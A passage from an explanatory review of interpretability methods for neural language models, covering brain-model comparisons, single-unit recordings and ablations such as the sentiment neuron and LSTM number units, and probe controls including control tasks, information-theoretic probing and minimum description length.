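The same problem affects comparisons between language models and the brain. Many of these use encoding models, which predict brain activity from a language model's activations, instead of comparing distances. In 2019 Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe did this for four language models, including ELMo and BERT, with recordings of people reading a story. They also changed the attention in some of BERT's lower layers and found that changes that helped predict brain activity could also improve BERT's performance on tests of grammar. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models. The best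 predicted nearly all the non-noise variation in some recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain activity better. This suggested that the human language system may also be built for prediction.

Some of their models with random weights also did fairly well, which should have invited caution. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the datasets from that study. The original analysis had assigned stimuli to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain activity changes slowly, and on such splits a feature that recorded only which stimuli were close together in time outperformed the language models. When each passage was kept entirely in one set, sentence length and position accounted for the success of the untrained models on the fMRI data the group studied most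 closely. These features and fixed word embeddings also explained much of the trained models' success, and context added a little more. The group continued this criticism in 2025 in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*.

These findings greatly weaken the argument that high scores alone show a real similarity, though they do not rule one out. They also undermine the idea that the transformer's design makes it brain-like even before training.

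Researchers still use RSA for such comparisons. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) compares units in large language models with electrodes inside the human brain. It calculates how much each unit's or electrode's responses differ between syntactic structures, then correlates the resulting matrices, both for the whole brain and for particular regions. Limiting the stimuli to these structures narrows what the models and brains could have in common, unless the structures also differ in some simpler way.

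*Margin-Regularized Structured Semantic Alignment for Brain-Language Correspondence* (2026) applies RSA to text embeddings and vectors derived from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. It compares the resulting correlation with those from randomly shuffled pairs and concludes that the brain signals preserve relations of meaning. Shuffling is a good test of whether the match is due to chance, but it can't show that the match is due to meaning. Frequent words, for example, tend to be short. If the brain responds differently to long and short words, and the embeddings differ between rare and frequent ones, the two sets of distances will be correlated. Shuffling would destroy this correlation just as it would one based on meaning.

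## What do single-unit recordings and lesions show when applied to networks?

Representational similarity analysis and most probes combine the activity of many units. Neuroscientists have two older methods for finding out what a particular part of the brain does. They record from a single cell with an electrode and note which sights or sounds make it fire. They also study people with brain damage and infer what the damaged part did from the abilities they have lost.

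Both methods are much easier to use on a network. To record from a unit, the experimenter reads its activation for as many inputs as desired. To imitate a lesion, the experimenter ablates a unit, which means fixing its activation, usually at zero, and running the network again. The experimenter can then restore the unit and ablate another, which is impossible with a patient.

A recording only shows that a unit's activity varies with something in the input, so it has the same weakness as a probe's score. Ablation can show that the network's output depends on the unit. (Researchers can also remove a single property from a whole layer, which raises separate problems.)

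### A network with dyslexia

In 1991 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice damaged a network to model acquired dyslexia, a loss of reading ability after brain damage. People with one form, deep dyslexia, may read "peach" as "apricot". They usually also confuse words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot". The first error might come from damage to stored meanings and the second from damage to letter recognition, so these patients would seem to have two separate injuries.

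Hinton and Shallice trained a network to turn the letters of 40 words into sets of semantic features. The feature units were connected in a loop with an extra group of units, so the pattern of features changed step by step until it settled on one of the learned meanings. They then damaged one part of the network at a time by removing units or connections or by adding noise to the weights. Wherever the damage was, the network tended to make both kinds of error.

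We can picture the learned meanings as valleys and the network's state as a ball that rolls into one of them. Words that look alike tend to start the ball in similar places, and words with similar meanings have neighbouring valleys. Damage shifts the ridges between the valleys, so the ball for "cat" may end up in the valley for "cot" or "dog". A single injury can therefore produce both visual and semantic errors, and the kind of error is a poor guide to which part is damaged. A network with 40 words is enough to show that patients' errors don't require two injuries, though it can't show that real patients have only one.

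### The sentiment neuron

The simplest way to record from a language network's units is to list the inputs that activate each one most. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) listed the top five inputs for each unit in a model that reads text one character at a time. About 40 units had patterns that a person could recognise. One responded to closing punctuation, and another often peaked at the ends of words. But a unit's top five inputs show little about how it responds to other inputs.

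The best-known unit of this kind is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, which in English is usually one character. They then trained a logistic regression on the network's final state to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They noticed that one unit contributed far more than the rest.

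A simple cut-off on the sentiment neuron classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Adding the other units would also have improved accuracy very little if they contained the same information as the sentiment neuron. The small difference therefore doesn't establish Radford and colleagues' conclusion that almost everything the model had retained about sentiment was in this one unit.

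Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by leaving the unit out. They used the original network but made their own training and test sets, so their figures differ slightly. SST and MR contain short film reviews, and CR contains customer reviews of products.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
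| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Without the sentiment neuron, the classifier did almost as well as before, and slightly better on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron. So the other units contained plenty of information about sentiment.

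However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input, not from the network, which had read each review with the unit intact. The other units could have received information from it during the reading. The result shows that the information was widespread by the end of the review, but not how the network would have behaved without the unit.

Radford and colleagues had better evidence that the unit influenced what the network wrote, even if other units did too. When they fixed the unit's value at 1 while the network generated text, the network wrote favourable reviews. When they fixed it at −1, the network wrote unfavourable ones, though some contained a favourable sentence.

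Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, so it is also not quite right to say that it represented the sentiment of a review. The final state of all the units together depended heavily on the last words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test review, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%.

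*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* later found that a single direction captured most of the sentiment in each of a range of models, and used interventions to show that this direction affected the models' behaviour. A direction is a weighted sum of many units, so a model can have a simple representation of sentiment without having a sentiment neuron.

### Two units for grammatical number

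Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, began with ablation. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that other researchers had trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They tested subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy". They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type and grammatical number, then tested the network repeatedly, each time with a different one of its 1,300 units fixed at zero.

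Ablating unit 776 or unit 988 had an unusually large effect. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms, where chance is 50%. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
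| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Natural sentences from an earlier study | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 affected only sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 affected only those with singular subjects. The damage was worst when a noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the two units carry the subject's number across the intervening words.

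They also showed how the units do this. Each LSTM unit updates its memory cell after every word:

$$C_t = f_t \, C_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{C}_t$$

Here $C_{t-1}$ is the old content and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the proposed new content. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each word. Despite its name, the forget gate preserves the old content when it is close to 1. Here is an idealised trace of the singular unit, with invented numbers:

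| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Proposed content | Cell after the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |

At "boy", the unit clears its cell and stores −1, which stands for a singular subject. The cell then keeps that value until the verb, even at "cars". If the forget gate had been 0 and the input gate 1 at "cars", the cell would have changed to 0.9 and lost the subject's number. The real gates behaved much like those of a unit that stores the number at the subject and holds it until the verb, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject.

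The network still handled easy sentences after losing any single unit, so information about grammatical number had to be available elsewhere too. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the activity of the rest of the network when it read the subject, then applied the decoder at later words. The decoder worked for several words, but after a second noun with a different number it gave the wrong answer almost every time. The rest of the network was evidently tracking the most recent noun. They identified ten units that did this, and ablating them impaired performance on easy sentences more than ablating random sets of ten.

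The two number units must also receive a signal for when to open and close their gates. To find units that might supply it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many grammatical phrases were open at each word, and a few units had unusually large weights. Ablating these units together impaired agreement when another noun came between the subject and the verb, though in one of the five tests they report, the result just missed statistical significance ($p = 0.052$).

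One of them, unit 1150, became active at the subject and stayed active until the verb, and then its activity dropped sharply. It had exceptionally strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While active, it therefore helps the number units keep their stored values and limits the effect of new words.

This is much better evidence than a selective response alone, because the activity, the connections and the ablations support the same account. The evidence for unit 1150 is somewhat weaker than for the two number units, since ablating it alone did not reduce agreement to chance. Ablating unit 988 made little difference on natural sentences, so its role was visible only in sentences designed to reveal it. The main findings recurred in networks trained from other random initial weights. Lakretz and colleagues predicted a similar division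 between short-range and long-range units in the human brain, and *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) extended the comparison.

### Are selective units important?

Lakretz's group found the important units first and then studied what they responded to. Researchers often work the other way round and assume that a unit with a clear response must be important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption in networks that classify images. They adapted a measure from neuroscience,

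$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. One that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

They ablated each unit in turn and measured how much worse the network performed. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a feature map, the output of one small filter applied across the image. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In networks trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating less selective units tended to do more damage. In a larger network trained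 on the ImageNet photographs, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. One plausible reason is that a unit that detects edges helps the network recognise every class, so it is important without being selective for any of them. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes only, and note that their results may not apply to units selective for other features. They also got similar results with mutual information, a measure that counts even a little information about many classes.

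Later studies at least partly contradicted this result. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes one that confirmed it for single units but found signs that selectivity was useful when many units were removed together. Another found that ablating units with a strong preference for a particular angle did more damage than ablating units with a weak preference. Redundancy could explain some of the disagreement. If two units carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect, so both will seem unimportant.

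Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because it tests a network that already relies on certain units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them perform worse.

The value used to replace a unit's activity can also affect how much damage a lesion does. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activity with its average did more damage in their networks than replacing it with zero, although the average might seem gentler.

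### Units with several meanings

Many units respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on the inner workings of language models, describes it as a core problem for the study of single neurons. The brain has a similar property. According to *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (Yang and Wang, 2020), neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to complex mixtures of the variables in a task.

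Suppose that a network stores sentiment $s$ and tense $t$ in two units as follows:

$$h_1 = s + t \qquad h_2 = s - t$$

Suppose two units encode sentiment $s$ and tense $t$ as $h_1 = s + t$ and $h_2 = s - t$. Both units respond to both properties, so a recording from either one alone is hard to interpret. A linear probe on the pair could still read each property perfectly, because $(h_1 + h_2)/2 = s$ and $(h_1 - h_2)/2 = t$. If an experimenter sets $h_1$ to zero, the sentiment reading becomes $(s - t)/2$, which is half as sensitive to sentiment and now also depends on tense. The tense reading is damaged in the same way, so it would be wrong to call the first unit a sentiment unit or a tense unit.

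This example has as many units as properties. A network may also represent more properties than it has units by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is only one possible explanation for units with several meanings. Some researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for the separate properties.

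### Borrowing the localiser task

Neuroscientists also select groups of voxels by function. The exact location of the language areas varies from person to person, so researchers find them in each participant with a short test called a localiser. The participant reads ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this test to 18 large language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every unit at the output of every layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 such units. For each one, they calculated

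$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{v_S/240 + v_N/240}}$$

where $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are its average activations for sentences and non-words, and $v_S$ and $v_N$ are the variances. They called the units with the highest values the model's "language network".

In ten of the models, they then ablated the top 0.125% to 1% of units and compared the effect with ablating the same number of random units. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing the top 1%, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1%. Ablating the top 0.125% lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Scores fell more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable than on some tasks that require drawing inferences.

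AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared these units with the human language areas. Both the units and the brain areas responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense. The selected units also predicted brain recordings better than randomly chosen units did, mainly when the comparison used a small share of the model's units.

The ablations clearly showed that units that distinguish sentences from non-words matter more for language tasks than random units do. The term "language network" is still partly an analogy. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact, which is a major reason for treating language as a separate system. The same separation is hard to demonstrate in a language model because it reads questions and writes answers in text. A model that can write only "foolfoolfool"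 would fail an arithmetic test whether or not the ablation had affected its arithmetic.

Random units are also a fairly weak comparison. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, added a stricter one, the least active units, when they tested localisers for two other abilities. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, they contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they contrasted hard and easy arithmetic. They ablated the most active 1% of units, the least active 1% and a random 1% in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images.

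Ablating the most active units did not cause a significantly larger drop in performance than the other ablations on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Units from the mathematics localiser also mattered more for the theory-of-mind tests than units from the theory-of-mind localiser. In the earlier study, only four models had shown specialised units for theory of mind and three for reasoning.

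Jamaa and colleagues suggest that their localisers used too few kinds of example. They also scored the models' written answers, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localiser, so their results don't overturn that finding, but do show that a localiser can select units with no special role in the ability it is meant to find.

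Other researchers have used narrower contrasts. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) looked for grammar units by contrasting acceptable sentences with nearly identical unacceptable ones. This is better controlled than contrasting sentences with non-words, because those also differ in meaning, familiarity and many other ways. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports the finding in its title. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected key neurons for each part of speech in Llama-3. Ablating the verb neurons changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons.

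The method of choosing the units can still affect the conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models, ranking units by their activation multiplied by its estimated effect on the output. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. In 12 of them, ablating the English units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. The difference between the languages reversed under another measure of importance, so these results don't establish that Chinese has its own units and English doesn't. The paper concludes only that most models have some language-specific structure that researchers can locate.

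In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues compared part of a language model's representations with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Experiments can test whether many parts of a model use the same representation, but they cannot by themselves confirm the analogy between a language model and conscious experience in brains.

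### Would these methods explain a machine that we understand?

Researchers who ablate part of a brain or a language model cannot check their explanation against a complete account of how the system works. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, the microprocessor in early home computers and games consoles. Because engineers designed the chip, its workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its behaviours.

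Jonas and Kording disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. These transistors are not dedicated to that game, though a neuroscientist might call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each performs a small step in general operations, such as adding numbers, that the games use differently. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, though these had no direct role in controlling it. Their analyses revealed real patterns in the data but did not come close to explaining how the processor works.

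This is a serious warning, but a method that fails on a microprocessor could still be useful for brains and trained networks. A microprocessor's designers had no reason to include many spare transistors, and one faulty part can stop everything. Brains and trained networks spread information over many units and often keep working after damage.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that networks make a better test of these tools because, like brains, they sum weighted inputs from many units and learn their connections, but researchers can observe and change every part of them. She counts single-cell selectivity among the tools that such tests had already put in doubt. She also cites a 2019 study of recurrent networks in which the results of representational similarity analysis depended partly on features unrelated to the networks'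 function.

The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers have no known answer to check their results against. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer their analysis towards it. She proposes using each method to form a hypothesis about the network and then testing that hypothesis with a new experiment. She and the computer scientist David Bau developed the argument in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* in 2023.

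Lakretz and colleagues had already done something similar in 2019. Their decoder suggested that other units tracked the most recent noun, and ablating ten such units impaired performance on the easy sentences, as the hypothesis predicted. But a successful prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is complete. Someone who claims "this transistor is needed for Donkey Kong" can correctly predict what happens when the transistor fails, but would go wrong using that claim to predict what the transistor does in a new program. A good test therefore has to include situations that the original experiment did not.

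## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a probe does well on its activations, something other than the network's training must explain the score. One possible explanation is that the probe learns the task from its thousands of labelled training examples and uses the activations only to identify the words.

### What probes find in untrained networks

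Conneau's group found in 2018 that encoders with random weights did surprisingly well on sentence properties. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) examined how such results depend on the amount of data used to train the probe. They compared LSTMs trained on four tasks (predicting words, translating, predicting the next sentence and reproducing the input) with LSTMs whose weights were small random numbers. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted either a word's part of speech (45 possible tags) or its supertag, one of 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

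The table gives accuracies in per cent, using the better of each network's two LSTM layers. The baseline assigns every word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Probe's training data | Part of speech: baseline | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Supertag: baseline | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
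| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

Training the network adds only about three points to part-of-speech accuracy when the probe is trained on all the data, but 20 points when it is trained on 1% of it. Zhang and Bowman suggested that a random hidden state still depends on the current word and its neighbours, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state, and the untrained networks did better than all the trained ones. Since the trained networks still gave better results on tagging, their hidden states must have contained something useful besides the identity of the words. This is a good argument that the networks learned some grammar from training, but it doesn't show how much of the 97.0% came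 from memorised word combinations.

The amount of data can reverse a comparison. The untrained LSTM scored 93.8% to the best autoencoder's 93.1% with all the data, but 74.5% to 82.3% with only 1% of it.

The untrained networks also change how earlier results on layers should be read. Belinkov's group had found that the first layer of a translation network was better than the second for predicting word structure. Zhang and Bowman found that the first layer was also better for predicting parts of speech in LSTMs with random weights, so part of the difference may come from the LSTM's design rather than from training.

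### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. In their control task for parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. If each occurrence had its own random label, nothing the probe learned in training would help on the test set.

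Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They measured it on the first LSTM layer of ELMo:

| Probe for part of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
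| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can learn most of the random labels. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's greater capacity might explain the small gain. They also tested ways to make MLPs more selective. Dropout, the most popular method, switches off random units during training, but it did not help consistently. Very small hidden layers and a well-tuned penalty on large weights worked better.

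The difference between the probes was larger when they had to find each word's head in the sentence. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Suppose the draw gives "last" to "the", "itself" to "dog" and "cat", and "first" to "chased". The labels for "the dog chased the cat" are then:

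| Word | Real head | Control head |
|---|---|---|
| the | dog | cat |
| dog | chased | dog |
| chased | none (root) | the |
| the | cat | cat |
| cat | chased | cat |

Hewitt and Liang compared an MLP with a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by a weighted sum of the products of their activations. The bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of 6.6. The MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, so it learned the control task's arbitrary rules slightly better than English grammar. Its 3.3-point advantage on the real task might therefore reflect its own capacity to learn. It might also reflect nonlinear information about grammar in ELMo, so they accepted that an MLP is sometimes the right choice.

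Selectivity does not measure how many points of a probe's score the network contributed, although Barez and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The control score shows how much a probe can memorise, not how much it did memorise on the real task. Memorising is also less useful for real tags, because many words have more than one. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, on the same collection of news text, giving every word its most common tag was right only 89.9% of the time.

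How much the probe contributes also depends on the representation. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

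*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to get the language model itself to output the label. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, which uses random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was less selective than the other probes in the study, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control-task accuracy measures the probe alone. If it did, a probe should learn random labels equally well from any representation.

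Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the original method for parts of speech. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the correct answer when the experimenters copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. To test for this, one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. The probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, so position can't fully explain their scores. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, measured in AUROC, the probability that a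 probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

### The argument for the strongest probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$. They argued that the most accurate probe is best for this purpose, and rejected the idea that a good probe should be weak.

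Their argument uses the probabilities that a probe gives to the possible labels. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of $q$, its loss on that example is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The average loss is the cross-entropy, $H_q(T \mid R)$, which has two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{KL}$$

$H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the property that remains when the representation is known. KL, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so

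$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, the entropy $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits, and the best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The representation must then contain at least about 3.38 bits about a word's part of speech, apart from sampling error. A weaker probe would give a lower figure for the same representation. On this view, saying that a probe has learned the task is the same as saying that the representation encodes the property, because a probe can predict labels for new sentences only as well as its input allows.

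However, the same theory makes the amount of information uninteresting. The data processing inequality implies that a layer cannot contain more information about a property than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's vectors do not contain less either, assuming that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors. In that case, the vectors determine the sentence $S$, and the inequality applies in both directions:

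$$I(T; S) \geq I(T; \text{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T; S)$$

The two quantities must therefore be equal. The assumption is mild, since even random vectors would almost never be identical. But a network with random weights would normally satisfy it too, so perfect probes would find the same information in trained and untrained networks. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the representation, only something about language.

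In practice, they compared BERT with a control function, which replaces a word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. They called the extra information in the contextual vector the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

Their main control was fastText, a set of ordinary word embeddings. For English parts of speech, the probe's cross-entropy was 0.39 bits with fastText, so the estimated gain from BERT was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of $H(T)$. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it was positive in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12.2%. They concluded that the part of speech of most words is not very ambiguous and that tagging is a poor test of what a contextual model encodes.

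In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because the contextual vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues, who had trained 50 deep MLPs for each estimate and picked the best, attributed the negative results to limited training data. This weakens the practical case for their approach, because the scores of even the strongest probes they could train partly reflected how easy the information was to learn.

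Pimentel and colleagues also objected to choosing probes by selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so this method favours probes that are bad at memorising, but knowing a language involves memorising words. They also disagreed with Hewitt and Liang about an error the MLP often made, which was to label singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang thought the MLP might be combining separate clues, a plural ending and a proper name, in a way that misrepresented ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues replied that more complex probes make fewer errors overall, so a researcher who wants to avoid such mistakes should use a better probe.

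### Measuring how easy information is to extract

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate the probe's contribution from the representation's, while Pimentel and colleagues wanted to know how much information the representation contains. If every layer of every network contains nearly the same information, researchers who want to compare them must measure how easily a probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that future work should do this, but they did not propose a measure. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) acknowledged a similar gap between what it measures and what it aims to study. It ranks probes by their estimates of mutual information, but its main aim is to study how information is structured, such as whether it is concentrated in a few units or spread over many.

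The two kinds of control are more alike than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that changing the labels and changing the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random. In the simplest case, the uncertainty about the labels is $H(T)$ whether the real labels are replaced by random ones with the same distribution and no relation to the representation, or the representation is replaced by random vectors. Any difference between the two baselines must then come from the probe's errors. The controls in the dispute do not fit this case, because Hewitt and Liang's labels depend on the word, which the representation helps identify, and fastText vectors are not random.

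Later in 2020, Tiago Pimentel, Naomi Saphra and colleagues proposed Pareto probing, which reports accuracy and complexity together. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is more accurate or simpler without being worse on the other measure. Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results illustrate this if we use control-task accuracy as a rough measure of complexity. The MLP with ten hidden units is not on the frontier, because the linear probe has the same accuracy of 97.2% and memorises less. The other three probes in the table are on it. From the simplest of these to the most complex, accuracy rises by only 0.3 points, while control-task accuracy rises by 28.8. A researcher who reports the whole frontier doesn't have to defend the choice of a single probe, but still has to choose a measure of complexity.

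### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined accuracy and effort in one number. Suppose Alice has a network's vectors and the correct labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which it gave probability $p$ would take $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the bits needed to send it must count too. A simple rule takes fewer bits to send than a long list of memorised words.

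Their online code includes this cost without sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree on a probe design and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without compression, and both train the same probe on it. She uses this probe to compress the next block, after which both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and so on. The total length is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

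where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ stands for the vectors and $y$ for their labels, block $i$ ends at example $t_i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Here is an invented example with 800 words and four possible labels, so an uncompressed label costs two bits:

| Words | Real labels: bits per label | Total | Random labels: bits per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
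| 1–100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| All | | 500 | | 800 |

On the last block, the probe predicts both sets of labels equally well, so a researcher who tested only the final probe would see no difference. But the random labels take 300 more bits because the probe needs more examples to learn them. The code length reflects the whole learning curve, whereas Zhang and Bowman had to compare separate results for different amounts of data.

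Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment for parts of speech, using an MLP with two hidden layers:

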